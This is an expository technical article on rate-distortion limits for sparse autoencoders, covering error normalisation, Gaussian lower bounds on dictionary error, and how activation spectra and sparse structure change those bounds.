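# Rate-distortion limits on how faithfully sparse dictionaries can explain model activations

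## Sparse dictionaries, reconstruction error and the cost of a code

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token. This list, called an activation, is a vector x with d coordinates, where d is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and several thousand in larger ones. People can rarely interpret a single coordinate on its own. Many researchers suspect that the model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by using overlapping directions, an idea called superposition. To try to separate these concepts, they use a sparse dictionary, which approximates each activation by a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept.

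In practice the sum misses part of the activation. It is hard to judge how large this error is without knowing how small it could have been. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, provides a way to find that minimum for codes in general. Applying it to sparse dictionaries takes some care, because interpretability researchers count active directions rather than the bits used in information theory.

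### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

The usual way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the baseline form. The encoder turns the activation x into a list z of n weights, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

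z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vz + b

W and V are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the n columns of V is one dictionary entry, so the product Vz is just the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight in z. The number of entries, n, is the width of the dictionary. The number of entries with a nonzero weight is the sparsity, k, which papers also write as L0. (A "sparser" code therefore has a lower k.)

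Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the total weight in use, which drives most weights to zero, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the error. The penalty also shrinks weights that should stay large, so Gao and colleagues drop it. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest weights and zeroes the rest, which makes k exact and leaves squared error as the main loss. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each entry and directly penalises the number of active entries. Its k varies from token to token, so papers report the average. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16K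 and 65K entries on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, aiming for 80 or 160 active entries per token. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, has 16 million entries.

As a toy example, let d = 3, let the offsets be zero, and let the activation be x = (3, 2, 0.5). Suppose two dictionary entries are active, (1, 0, 0) with weight 1.5 and (0.6, 0.8, 0) with weight 2.5. The decoder adds (1.5, 0, 0) to (1.5, 2, 0) and gets x̂ = (3, 2, 0). The remainder is (0, 0, 0.5), a squared error of 0.25. If the dictionary also has the entry (0, 0, 1), giving it a weight of 0.5 removes the error but raises k from 2 to 3. Designers of real SAEs face the same tradeoff, and they usually compare designs by their frontiers, meaning the lowest error each design reaches at each sparsity.

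### What the error is a fraction of

A squared error of 0.25 means little until one knows how big the activations are. Papers therefore divide it by some baseline, and the result is the normalised error (NMSE). The commonest baseline is the variance:

NMSE = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over the data. Many papers call this ratio the fraction of variance unexplained, and report one minus the ratio as "variance explained". As *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, a value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, a value of 1 is no better than answering with the mean every time, and values above 1 are possible.

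The other common baseline is the squared length of the activation, and it can give a very different number. In the toy case, the squared length of x is 13.25, so the error is 1.9% of it. If the mean activation is (2, 2, 0), the squared distance of x from the mean is 1.25, and the same error is 20% of that.

Papers also differ in how they normalise the error. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates and rescale the result to length one. They then compute the error and divide it by the error of always predicting the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) also reports its error, 0.129, for centred activations of unit length. Rescaling makes every token count about equally, whereas on raw activations the longest vectors dominate the average. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the variance of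 the error, coordinate by coordinate, by the variance of the activations. This measure is slightly more lenient because a reconstruction that is off by the same vector on every token has zero error variance and gets a perfect score.

The choice of baseline can change how faithful an SAE appears. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. In these models' middle layers, a single direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the total variance. If w is that direction's share, the total normalised error is w times the error along the direction plus (1 − w) times the error in everything else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, and the error in everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported figure. For Qwen-2.5-7B,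 that factor is roughly 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries, the factor is only about 2.1. An SAE can thus appear to have almost no room for improvement while still falling well short on what a reader would want explained, and any theoretical limit stated as a share of total variance has the same problem.

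### The fewest bits for a given error

Claude Shannon founded rate-distortion theory in 1948 and gave it its general form in 1959. In this theory, a sender observes something and a receiver wants an approximate copy of it. They agree beforehand on a codebook, which is a list of M possible reconstructions. The sender picks one and transmits its number in the list, which takes log₂ M bits. The rate is the number of bits used per thing described, and the distortion is the average error of the copy.

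Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, works through one of the smallest possible cases, in which a sender sees two flips of a fair coin and may transmit one bit. The sender transmits the first flip, and the receiver fills in the second with a fixed guess. The rate is half a bit per flip, and a quarter of the flips are wrong on average. No code for blocks of two flips does better. But codes for very long blocks can achieve the same 25% error rate with only 0.189 bits per flip.

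The rate-distortion function R(D) is that long-block limit: the fewest bits per item with which any code can keep the average error at or below D. Shannon's theorem turns it into a formula,

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all random rules for producing X̂ from X whose average error is at most D.

I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the copy X̂ contains about the original X. The copy cannot contain more information about the original than the sender transmitted, so this quantity is a lower bound on the rate of any code that produces the copy. The curve also gives the lowest error possible at a given rate. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to shortening language model prompts and stress that the limit holds for every choice of encoder and decoder.

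For activations, the natural item to encode is one whole vector, so the rate is measured in bits per activation. An SAE encodes each activation separately rather than in long blocks, so its rate cannot fall below R(D) and may well be unable to reach it. The basic form of the theorem also assumes that items are independent, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not. A code that handled whole passages at once could use this dependence to achieve a lower rate, though the single-activation limit still holds for any code that treats tokens one at a time.

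The best-known exact answer is for a single number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance σ², when the error is squared error:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D up to σ², and 0 beyond that.

If the squared error may be 10% of the variance, then R = ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.66 bits. An error of 1% takes twice as many bits, about 3.32. Solving for the error gives D = σ² × 2^(−2R), so each extra bit divides the squared error by four, and zero error would take infinitely many bits. In the textbook chapter *Rate Distortion Theory*, Cover and Thomas (1991) compare this limit with a one-bit code that transmits only a number's sign. That code leaves an error of 0.363σ², while the limit at one bit is 0.25σ². Coding long blocks of numbers together can bring the error down toward the limit, even when the numbers are independent.

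The Gaussian formula is useful even if activations are not exactly Gaussian, because no other distribution with the same variance needs more bits. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* prove this and show that the saving is no larger than a certain measure of how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. When a vector's variance differs between directions, the same reasoning applies to each direction, and bits go only to directions whose variance exceeds a threshold.

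### Why a count of active entries is not a rate

An SAE fits fairly naturally into Shannon's framework. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) describe a sender who runs the encoder and transmits z, and a receiver who uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. Each active entry takes B bits for its value, rounded to finite precision, and up to log₂ n bits for its index. With k of the n entries active, the total is at most about k(B + log₂ n), which is about 1,400 bits per activation for one GPT-2 dictionary.

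The number of bits needed to specify which entries are active depends on the dictionary's width n as well as on k. Since the order of the entries doesn't matter, the exact number is log₂ C(n, k). With 80 active entries, that is about 725 bits for a dictionary of 16,384 entries and about 885 bits for one of 65,536. A plot of error against sparsity puts both dictionaries at k = 80, even though the wider one has about 160 more bits to work with. Gao and colleagues make the same objection to comparing errors across widths, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck and so reaches a low error more easily.

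Two codes with the same n and k can need different numbers of bits. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studies dictionaries whose entries switch on in fixed blocks, so that one label identifies a whole block. If 32 of 4,096 entries are active, identifying them one by one takes about 266 bits. If the entries come in blocks of four, identifying the eight active blocks takes about 65 bits.

The problem becomes severe when the dictionary's width has no limit. Suppose activations lie in a plane and point in every direction, and a dictionary has n entries spaced evenly around the circle, only one of which can be active (k = 1). The worst-case activation points midway between two entries, and the best weight on either one leaves an error of sin²(π/n) of the activation's squared length. This error is 14.6% with 8 entries, 3.8% with 16 and 0.24% with 64. Going from 8 to 64 entries leaves k at 1 but raises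 the number of bits needed to name the active entry from 3 to 6.

The example in the plane generalizes to higher dimensions. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 reconstructs everything perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Such widths are impractical. With one active entry, a dictionary would need more than 10³⁸³ entries to reconstruct every direction in 768 dimensions with a squared error of at most 10% of its squared length. But a lower bound on error that depends only on k must hold for dictionaries of every width, so it cannot be greater than zero.

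The same incentive exists at ordinary widths. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate it with two unrelated concepts, A and B, each present half the time. A dictionary with one entry for each has on average one active entry. Replacing these with three entries, "A alone", "B alone" and "both", leaves the reconstructions identical and lowers the average number of active entries to 0.75, so the new dictionary is strictly better by the usual standard. But if each entry is coded separately, as their accounting assumes, the average code length rises from 2 bits to about 2.43. The third entry does shorten the code when A and B occur together often enough. Taken to its limit, minimising k gives a dictionary with one entry per activation in the dataset, which is a lookup table. Shannon's setting does not count the bits needed to describe the shared codebook, so comparisons of dictionaries of very different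 sizes on finite data should add the bits needed to describe each dictionary, spread over the activations it encodes.

A useful bound therefore has to fix something besides k. One option is to fix the width n. Every reconstruction must then lie in one of C(n, k) flat k-dimensional pieces, and when k is well below d, those pieces cannot come close to every possible activation. Fixing n and k still does not set a rate, because the weights are real numbers and a single real number can take infinitely many bits to write down. The other option is to round the weights and count all the bits, so that the SAE can be compared with any other code on the same terms.

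These options lead to two separate questions. The first is what the lowest error is that any dictionary with n entries can achieve using at most k of them at a time, with no limit on the weights. The second is what the lowest error is that any code, with or without a dictionary, can achieve with a given number of bits per activation.

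## A lower bound for any dictionary when the vectors are Gaussian

The lowest error that a dictionary of fixed width and sparsity can reach depends on the vectors it reconstructs. For vectors that are pure Gaussian noise, a fairly simple formula gives a proven lower bound on this error.

Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues proved this bound in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (2006), while studying how to remove noise from signals. One method replaces the noisy signal with the nearest sparse sum of dictionary entries, and relies on the dictionary fitting the signal well and the noise poorly. To find out how much noise this removes, they needed to know how well a sparse sum can fit noise alone. Their noise is white and Gaussian, meaning that its d coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance σ². The variance is the same in every direction, so the noise has no pattern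 that a dictionary could be fitted to.

### What the theorem states

The set of entries that are active for a given vector is its support. A dictionary of n entries has J = C(n, k) possible supports of size k. If x is a white Gaussian vector and x̂ is the best approximation to it with at most k active entries, then

E‖x − x̂‖² / (dσ²) ≥ c(1 − k/d), where c = J^(−2/(d−k)) × (k/d)^(k/(d−k)).

(The paper writes N, M and K for d, n and k.) The left side is the error normalised by the variance. The right side depends only on d, n and k, so the bound holds for every dictionary of that size. It also holds at every finite size, not just in the limit of long vectors.

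The factor 1 − k/d is the error of a method that must use the same k directions for every vector, since those directions capture k/d of the variance of white noise. The factor c limits how much a dictionary can reduce this error by choosing a different support for each vector.

The bound also applies to a sparse autoencoder that uses at most k active entries for each vector, as one with a TopK encoder does. Its weights can't be negative and its encoder may miss the best support, but both of these can only raise the error. Its decoder also adds a fixed offset b to every reconstruction, and the bound still holds because the theorem allows the Gaussian to have any mean. Designs that control only the average number of active entries need a separate argument.

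### How the proof works

The proof turns the sparse approximation into a code and applies Shannon's limit to it. Unrounded weights would take infinitely many bits to send, so Fletcher and colleagues imagine a sender who rounds them. They calculate the code's total error, then subtract the part due to rounding.

The sender first finds the best sparse approximation x̂ and transmits its support, which takes at most log₂ J bits. The active entries span a flat k-dimensional space, and the sender uses another b bits to say roughly where in that space x̂ lies. The receiver ends up with a rounded version, x̂′. (The sender is free to encode many vectors together, so b doesn't have to be a whole number.)

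This code uses log₂ J + b bits for d Gaussian coordinates. By the Gaussian rate-distortion formula, its total error, as a share of the variance, is at least

2^(−2(log₂ J + b)/d).

Given the support, only k numbers remain to be encoded, and on average x̂ varies no more than x does. No distribution is harder to encode than a Gaussian with the same variance, so b bits are enough to reduce the rounding error to at most 2^(−2b/k) of the variance.

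The two errors are at right angles. The sparse approximation is the point of the k-dimensional space closest to x, so x − x̂ is perpendicular to that space, while the rounding error x̂ − x̂′ lies inside it. By Pythagoras, the squared error of the whole code is the squared error of the sparse approximation plus the squared rounding error. Subtracting gives

sparse error ≥ 2^(−2(log₂ J + b)/d) − 2^(−2b/k).

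The dictionary doesn't involve b at all, so this inequality is true for every b, and the best bound comes from the b that makes the right side largest. With too few bits the rounding error swamps the result, and with too many the first term becomes small. The best value is

b = k/(d−k) × (log₂ J + (d/2) log₂(d/k)).

At this value the first term equals c and the second equals c × k/d. Their difference is the bound in the theorem.

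A second version of the theorem accounts for how often a dictionary uses each support. If some supports are much more common than others, the sender can give them shorter codes, and the average number of bits needed to identify the support falls from log₂ J to its entropy, H. Replacing log₂ J with H gives a bound that is at least as high. A dictionary that mostly uses the same few supports therefore can't do as well on noise as one that uses its supports evenly.

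There is also a sharper version for vectors with mean zero and a dictionary without an offset. In that case the variance of x̂ is smaller than that of x by exactly the error in question, so the rounding step costs less. The paper's appendix arrives at

c(1 − k/d) / (1 − ck/d).

The theorem in the main text has 1 − c in the denominator instead, which must be a misprint. If k is a quarter of a large d and n is only slightly larger than k, that formula requires the error to exceed 100% of the variance, but k fixed directions leave only 75% unexplained.

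### The bound for a dictionary of realistic size

Suppose the vectors have dimension 768, as in GPT-2 small, and the dictionary has 32 times as many entries, 24,576, of which it uses 32 at a time. Specifying which 32 are used takes log₂ J ≈ 349 bits, and the formula for b gives about 92 bits for the weights. The total is 441 bits, or 0.57 bits per coordinate. At that rate, no code for white Gaussian vectors can have an error below 0.451 of the variance. Subtracting the rounding error of 0.019 gives a lower bound of about 0.43 for the dictionary.

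So with 32 active entries, no dictionary of this size can explain more than 57% of the variance of white noise. A fixed set of 32 directions would explain about 4%, so nearly all of the possible gain comes from choosing the support. The sharper zero-mean formula raises the lower bound on the unexplained fraction only slightly, to 0.44. Uneven use of the supports raises it more. If the entropy of the support were half of 349 bits, the bound would be 0.60.

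Choosing the weights freely can also reduce the error. With weights fixed in advance, the 349 bits that name the support would be the whole code, and its error could not be below 0.53.

This lower bound does not apply to GPT-2's real activations, because they have far more variance in some directions than in others, which a dictionary can exploit.

The next table keeps d = 768 and n = 24,576 and varies the number of active entries.

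| Active entries (k) | Bits to name the support | Lower bound on normalised error | Fall in the bound when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 189 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 32 | 349 | 0.43 | 6% |
| 64 | 637 | 0.21 | 12% |
| 128 | 1,150 | 0.05 | 24% |

### Why extra width helps so little

The last column follows from the way n enters the formula. When n is much larger than k, the number of supports is close to n^k/k!. The width appears nowhere else, so the bound is proportional to

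n^(−2k/(d−k)).

In the plane, with one active entry, the exponent is −2 and doubling the width divides the error by about four, as in the earlier example of entries spaced around a circle. With d = 768 and k = 32, the exponent is −64/736, or about −0.087, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by 0.94. Halving the bound takes 11.5 doublings, or about 71 million entries in total, and bringing it down to 0.10 would take about 500 billion entries. Using 64 active entries instead of 32 also halves the original bound, with no extra width.

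The formula implies that the width needed for a given error grows as the error to the power −(d−k)/(2k), which is −11.5 here. *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2018) derives upper and lower bounds on how many entries a dictionary needs if every possible vector is to have a good sparse approximation. The paper finds the same pattern, with the required width growing only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks but exponentially as the representation becomes sparser. It concludes that such universal dictionaries are practical only when the representation is moderately sparse.

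These exponents are for white Gaussian vectors. On real activations, researchers have to measure the effect of width.

### How close a dictionary can come to the bound

A lower bound is useful only if it is reasonably close to the error some dictionary can achieve. In the plane, we can check this exactly. If n lines through the origin are evenly spaced and each vector uses the nearest one, the average error is close to 0.82/n² of the variance. The theorem's lower bound is 0.25/n², which has the right dependence on width but is too low by a factor of about 3.3.

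Fletcher and colleagues ran simulations in 4, 6 and 10 dimensions with one or two active entries, and in 100 dimensions with one. They had to keep the problems small because they searched for the optimal approximation every time. They tested dictionaries of directions chosen to be as far apart as possible and dictionaries of random directions. The measured errors were always above the bound and fell with width at the predicted rate. The carefully spaced dictionaries did only slightly better than the random ones, as expected for noise, which has no structure to learn.

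Akçakaya and Tarokh give a second proof in *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*, using geometry instead of coding. They consider vectors of fixed length whose directions are spread evenly over a sphere. Each support corresponds to a flat k-dimensional plane, and the points of the sphere within a given distance of that plane form a band that they call a generalised cap. They calculate the fraction of the sphere that one cap covers, so J caps cover at most J times that fraction. If this total is less than the whole sphere, some vectors must be further than the given distance from every plane. Adding up over all distances gives a lower bound on the average error.

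They work with complex numbers, so their exponents look slightly different, but for long vectors their formula has the same form as the sharper one in Fletcher and colleagues' appendix. This is further evidence that the appendix is right and the main text has a misprint. It also means that the rounding trick doesn't limit the result, since a proof without rounding leads to the same form.

Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, proved that some dictionaries reach the bound, provided they are enormous. They start from Aaron Wyner's result on covering a sphere. For any D below 1 and long enough vectors, a dictionary with slightly more than (1/D)^(d/2) entries can reduce every vector's error to a fraction D of its squared length using just one entry. Jeong and Kim then apply the same dictionary to what is left over, and repeat this at each step. Each step multiplies the error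 by D or less, so k steps leave at most a fraction D^k of the squared length. In terms of the width n, this is n^(−2k/d), and the lower bound has the same value when k is fixed and the vectors are very long.

Surprisingly, the greedy procedure, which picks the best entry at each step and never revises earlier picks, does as well in this limit as a search over all supports. It is also surprising that the result holds for every vector, not just on average. If the dictionary's size grows exponentially in d, even at a small rate, and k grows at all, then every vector has a good sparse approximation.

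This result doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders because the construction needs an exponentially large dictionary. In 768 dimensions, it would need about 10²³ entries even if each step removed only 13% of the error. The formula also fails at ordinary widths. For 24,576 entries with 32 active, n^(−2k/d) is 0.431, which is just below the lower bound of 0.433, so no dictionary can achieve it.

*Sparse approximation based on a random overcomplete basis* (Nakanishi-Ohno, Obuchi and colleagues, 2015) studies a case closer to practice, in which the dictionary has random entries and its width is a fixed multiple of the dimension. It uses the replica method, a not fully rigorous technique from statistical physics, and checks the predictions against simulations. If one always finds the best support, the error of a very wide random dictionary falls as n^(−2k/(d−k)). The lower bound has the same exponent,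 so the error of a random dictionary exceeds the bound by at most a constant factor.

Finding the best support is hard because there are so many candidates. Early sparse autoencoders instead used an L1 penalty, which takes less computation. In Nakanishi-Ohno and colleagues' analysis, the shrunken weights that this penalty produces keep the error from ever falling below (1 − k/d)² of the variance, however wide the random dictionary is. For k = 32 and d = 768, that is 92%. Keeping the support that the penalty selects but refitting the weights removes this floor, but the error then falls only as 1/ln(n/d). In their tests with n = 2d, orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that refits all the weights after each new entry, did much better than the L1 penalty but still fell short of the best support.

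### Sparse sums as good codes

The bound of 0.43 is based on the number of active entries and allows the weights to take any value. For Gaussian vectors, a code made of sparse sums need not use more bits than the best code of any kind.

The evidence comes from sparse regression codes, which engineers developed to compress data. These codes divide a dictionary of random entries into sections and build each reconstruction as a weighted sum of one entry from every section. The sender and receiver fix the weights beforehand, so the bits only need to identify the chosen entries. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (Venkataramanan, Joseph and Tatikonda, 2012) proved that with an optimal encoder and long vectors, these codes reach the Gaussian rate-distortion limit at rates above about 1.15 bits per coordinate, which corresponds to errors below about 20% of the variance. *The Rate-Distortion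 Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (Venkataramanan and Tatikonda, 2014) extended the result to all errors.

The width of these dictionaries grows only as a power of d, so they are much smaller than Jeong and Kim's. But their number of active entries is much larger and grows almost as fast as d.

The optimal encoder is too slow to run, so Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda (2012), in a companion paper with the same main title, designed a greedy one. It goes through the sections in order, picks the entry in each that best matches the remaining error, and subtracts that entry multiplied by its fixed weight. Its error also approaches the Gaussian limit as d grows, but the excess shrinks only in proportion to log log d / log d. Their simulations used sizes familiar from sparse autoencoder training. In one, each vector had 705 coordinates and the encoder chose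 46 entries from a dictionary of about 4.5 million. At 0.79 bits per coordinate, the error was 0.397, compared with a limit of 0.333. At 2.96 bits, it was 0.033, about twice the limit of 0.017.

The idea of sections also gives a rough estimate of the achievable error in the GPT-2-sized example. Suppose we divide 24,576 random directions into 32 sections of 768 and go through them in order, giving the best-matching entry in each section whatever weight, positive or negative, reduces the error most. Each step removes about 1.5% of the remaining error, and after 32 steps about 0.62 of the variance is left. A random dictionary can therefore explain more than a third of the variance of white noise, which has no structure. The lowest possible error for white noise at this size is between 0.44 and 0.62.

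## Which bounds carry over to real activations

The lower bound of 0.43 for a GPT-2-sized dictionary assumes white noise. Real activations have unequal variances, and they have further structure because a model computes them from text. Either difference can let a dictionary get below 0.43.

A partial repair is to replace the white noise with a Gaussian that has the same covariance as the activations (the same variances and correlations between coordinates). This accounts for the first difference but not the second, and the result is no longer a lower bound.

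### The Gaussian as the hardest source

Among random numbers with the same variance, a Gaussian needs the most bits to reach a given squared error, and the same is true of a Gaussian vector among vectors with the same covariance. The best random rule for copying a Gaussian vector is linear. It shrinks the vector by some factor along each direction and adds independent Gaussian noise. Applying this rule to a different source with the same covariance gives the same squared error, because the error of a linear rule depends only on the covariance. The information the copy contains about the original is the entropy of the copy minus the entropy of the added noise. For a given covariance, the copy's entropy is highest when the copy is Gaussian, so the other source reaches the same error with the same number of bits or fewer.

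A Gaussian calculation with measured covariances gives an upper bound on R(D) for activations. Some code achieves distortion D at or below this rate, and the best code may need a much lower rate.

There is also a general lower bound, due to Shannon, which Wang and Gündüz (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling*, state as

R(D) ≥ h(X) − (d/2) log₂(2πeD/d).

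Here D is the total squared error over all d coordinates, and h(X) is the differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. The bound is exact for a Gaussian at small errors. But h(X) falls without limit as the data concentrate on a thin set, which makes the bound useless. This happens with both sparse sums and activations.

### Reverse water-filling

For a Gaussian vector with unequal variances, the best way to divide the bits between directions is called reverse water-filling. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), and choose a water level θ. As *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) sets out, a direction with variance above θ gets enough bits to bring its error down to θ, and a direction with variance below θ gets none, so its error is its whole variance:

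Dᵢ = min(θ, λᵢ), R = sum of ½ log₂(λᵢ/Dᵢ).

The sender picks θ so that the errors add up to the permitted total.

Suppose two directions have variances 9 and 1, and the total error allowed is 1. The water level θ is then 0.5. The first direction needs ½ log₂ 18 ≈ 2.1 bits and the second needs ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5, for a total of about 2.6 bits. If the same total variance is split equally, each direction needs ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits, or about 3.3 in total. If the total error allowed is 4, θ for variances 9 and 1 rises to 3. The weaker direction then gets no bits, and the code needs about 0.8 bits in total, compared with 1.3 for equal variances.

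*SPECTRA* (2026) already applies this rule to the keys (vectors that the attention mechanism stores for each token) in layer 16 of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, and drops the directions that get no bits.

### How unequal the variances are in language models

Several papers have measured how variance is spread across directions in real activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) collected activations of about 5,000 dimensions from all layers of several models and scaled each activation to length one. Thirty principal directions accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variance.

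*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is 1 if a single direction has all the variance and d if all directions share it equally. The ratio is 1.4 in the final layer of GPT-2 small, 1.17 in the final layer of GPT-2 medium, and 1.02 in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

The spectrum also depends on how a model was trained. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained models of 12, 36 and 48 layers and fitted power laws, λⱼ ∝ j^(−α), to the tails of their spectra. Models that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had systematically different spectra, so two models that predict text equally well can have different Gaussian limits.

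If the variances of a Gaussian with d = 768 fall as 1/j, a description using the 441 bits of the white-noise example must leave at least 0.17 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.451 for white noise. The measured spectra are more concentrated than this 1/j spectrum, which has a participation ratio of about 32 and, in 4,096 dimensions, would have 45% of its variance in the top 30 directions.

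The proof by Fletcher and colleagues still works if the water-filling error replaces the white-noise error. With 24,576 entries and 32 active, the lower bound on a dictionary's error falls from 0.43 to about 0.155. A fixed set of 32 directions would explain 56% of the variance, compared with 4% for white noise. But the 0.155 bound holds only for Gaussian vectors, so a dictionary could do better on non-Gaussian activations with the same covariance.

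A reconstruction with low squared error may also leave out much of what the model uses. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports that keeping only the top 32 principal directions of GPT-2's final layer raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 29.3 to 269. The Gaussian calculation assigns few or no bits to low-variance directions, even if later computation depends on them.

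### If activations really were sparse sums

If the hope behind SAEs is right, an activation is a sum of a few true directions. A source of that kind is far from Gaussian, and information theorists have studied its simplest version. Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, considers a number that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with variance 1. Its overall variance is p. For errors D below p,

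(p/2) log₂(p/D) ≤ R(D) ≤ H(p) + (p/2) log₂(p/D),

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The upper bound describes a simple code in which the sender says which numbers are nonzero and then describes their values. For the lower bound, imagine that the receiver learns for free which numbers are nonzero. The Gaussian calculation gives a second upper bound of ½ log₂(p/D).

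With p = 0.1 and an error of 1% of the variance, the lower bound is 0.33 bits per number and the upper bound is 0.80, while the Gaussian calculation gives 3.32. Shannon's lower bound is useless here because the probability mass at zero makes the differential entropy minus infinity. Chang therefore proves a better bound by showing that any accurate code must also contain most of the information about which numbers are nonzero. As the error goes to zero, this raises the lower bound by p log₂(1/p), which closes nearly all of the gap to the upper bound when p is small.

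Wang and Gündüz study a more general case in which a vector comes from one of many Gaussians and a hidden label T says which. If R(D | T) is the rate when both sides know the label, then

R(D | T) ≤ R(D) ≤ R(D | T) + I(X; T).

For a sparse sum, the label is the set of active directions. The extra rate I(X; T) is the information the vector contains about its label, and is never more than the bits needed to name the set. Wang and Gündüz also show that if each vector is a sparse sum plus a little Gaussian noise in every direction, the upper bound is exact once the permitted error per coordinate is below the noise variance.

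In the GPT-2-sized example, suppose 24,576 true directions of length one are scattered at random in 768 dimensions. Each is active independently with probability 1/768, so 32 are active on average, and the active weights are Gaussian with mean zero. Naming the active set takes about 353 bits, and describing the weights to within 10% of the variance takes another 53, so 406 bits are enough. The covariance of this source is almost white, and a Gaussian with the same covariance would need about 1,270 bits. The sparse structure therefore saves more than two-thirds of the bits, which can't be seen from the covariance alone.

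Real dictionary entries differ in how often they are active. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that activation frequency in the middle of the ranking falls roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between 1.0 and 1.2. If frequency fell exactly as 1/rank, with 32 entries still active on average, identifying the active entries would take about 230 bits, compared with 353 if all entries were equally common.

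Under the sparse-sum assumption behind SAEs, a dictionary of the true directions would reconstruct every activation perfectly if it were allowed as many active entries as there are active directions. Any error in a trained SAE at this sparsity would be due to a dictionary that is too small or badly learned, or an encoder that picks the wrong entries or weights. So the assumption gives no positive lower bound on the error. A positive bound has to come from some way in which activations fail to be sparse sums.

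### Sending the text instead

A much shorter code for activations ignores their geometry and sends the tokens instead. A language model computes its activations from the tokens by a fixed procedure, so a receiver who has the model can rebuild the exact activations of a whole sequence at every layer. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this code needs at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits per token.

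The sender needs even fewer bits if likely tokens get shorter codes. With codes based on the model's own predictions, the average is log₂ of the perplexity, or about 4.9 bits per token at GPT-2's perplexity of 29.3. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, formalizes this argument for the keys and values that a model stores while processing text, and gets 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token for perplexities of 10 to 20. For a model of roughly 70 billion parameters, the paper compares this with a method that rounds each stored vector separately and uses about 3.9 million bits per token. The ratio of about 914,000 is theoretical, and a receiver who used the text would have to run the model again.

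No code that exactly reproduces the activations for a whole sequence can be shorter than the best code for the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts give different activations, and they recover the exact text from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2. Exact activations therefore determine the text, so any code for them is also a code for the text.

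The saving is smaller for a single activation. The activation at position 500 depends on all 500 tokens up to that point, so describing it alone by its text takes about 2,400 bits. This gives zero error, for which the Gaussian formula requires infinitely many bits. With the 1/j spectrum, sending the text takes fewer bits than the Gaussian calculation gives once the permitted error is below about 0.5% of the variance. Texts of bounded length can produce only finitely many activations, so the activations' differential entropy is minus infinity and Shannon's lower bound places no constraint on the rate.

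The unconstrained limit is therefore very low, but it is of little use for judging explanations, because someone who receives the text and reruns the model gets perfect activations without learning what the directions in them mean. A limit on how well a dictionary can explain activations has to come from requiring the reconstruction to be a sum of a few entries from a fixed-size list.

### Estimating R(D) from samples

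An estimate of R(D) for single activations would still be useful for bounding the error of any dictionary. *Learning finite-dimensional coding schemes with nonlinear reconstruction maps* (Lee and Raginsky, 2018) shows how to derive such a bound. A decoder with M possible outputs cannot have a lower error than the rate-distortion limit at log₂ M bits. If the decoder takes continuous inputs from a bounded region, one can round them to a fine grid and subtract an allowance for the rounding from the limit, much as in the white-noise proof.

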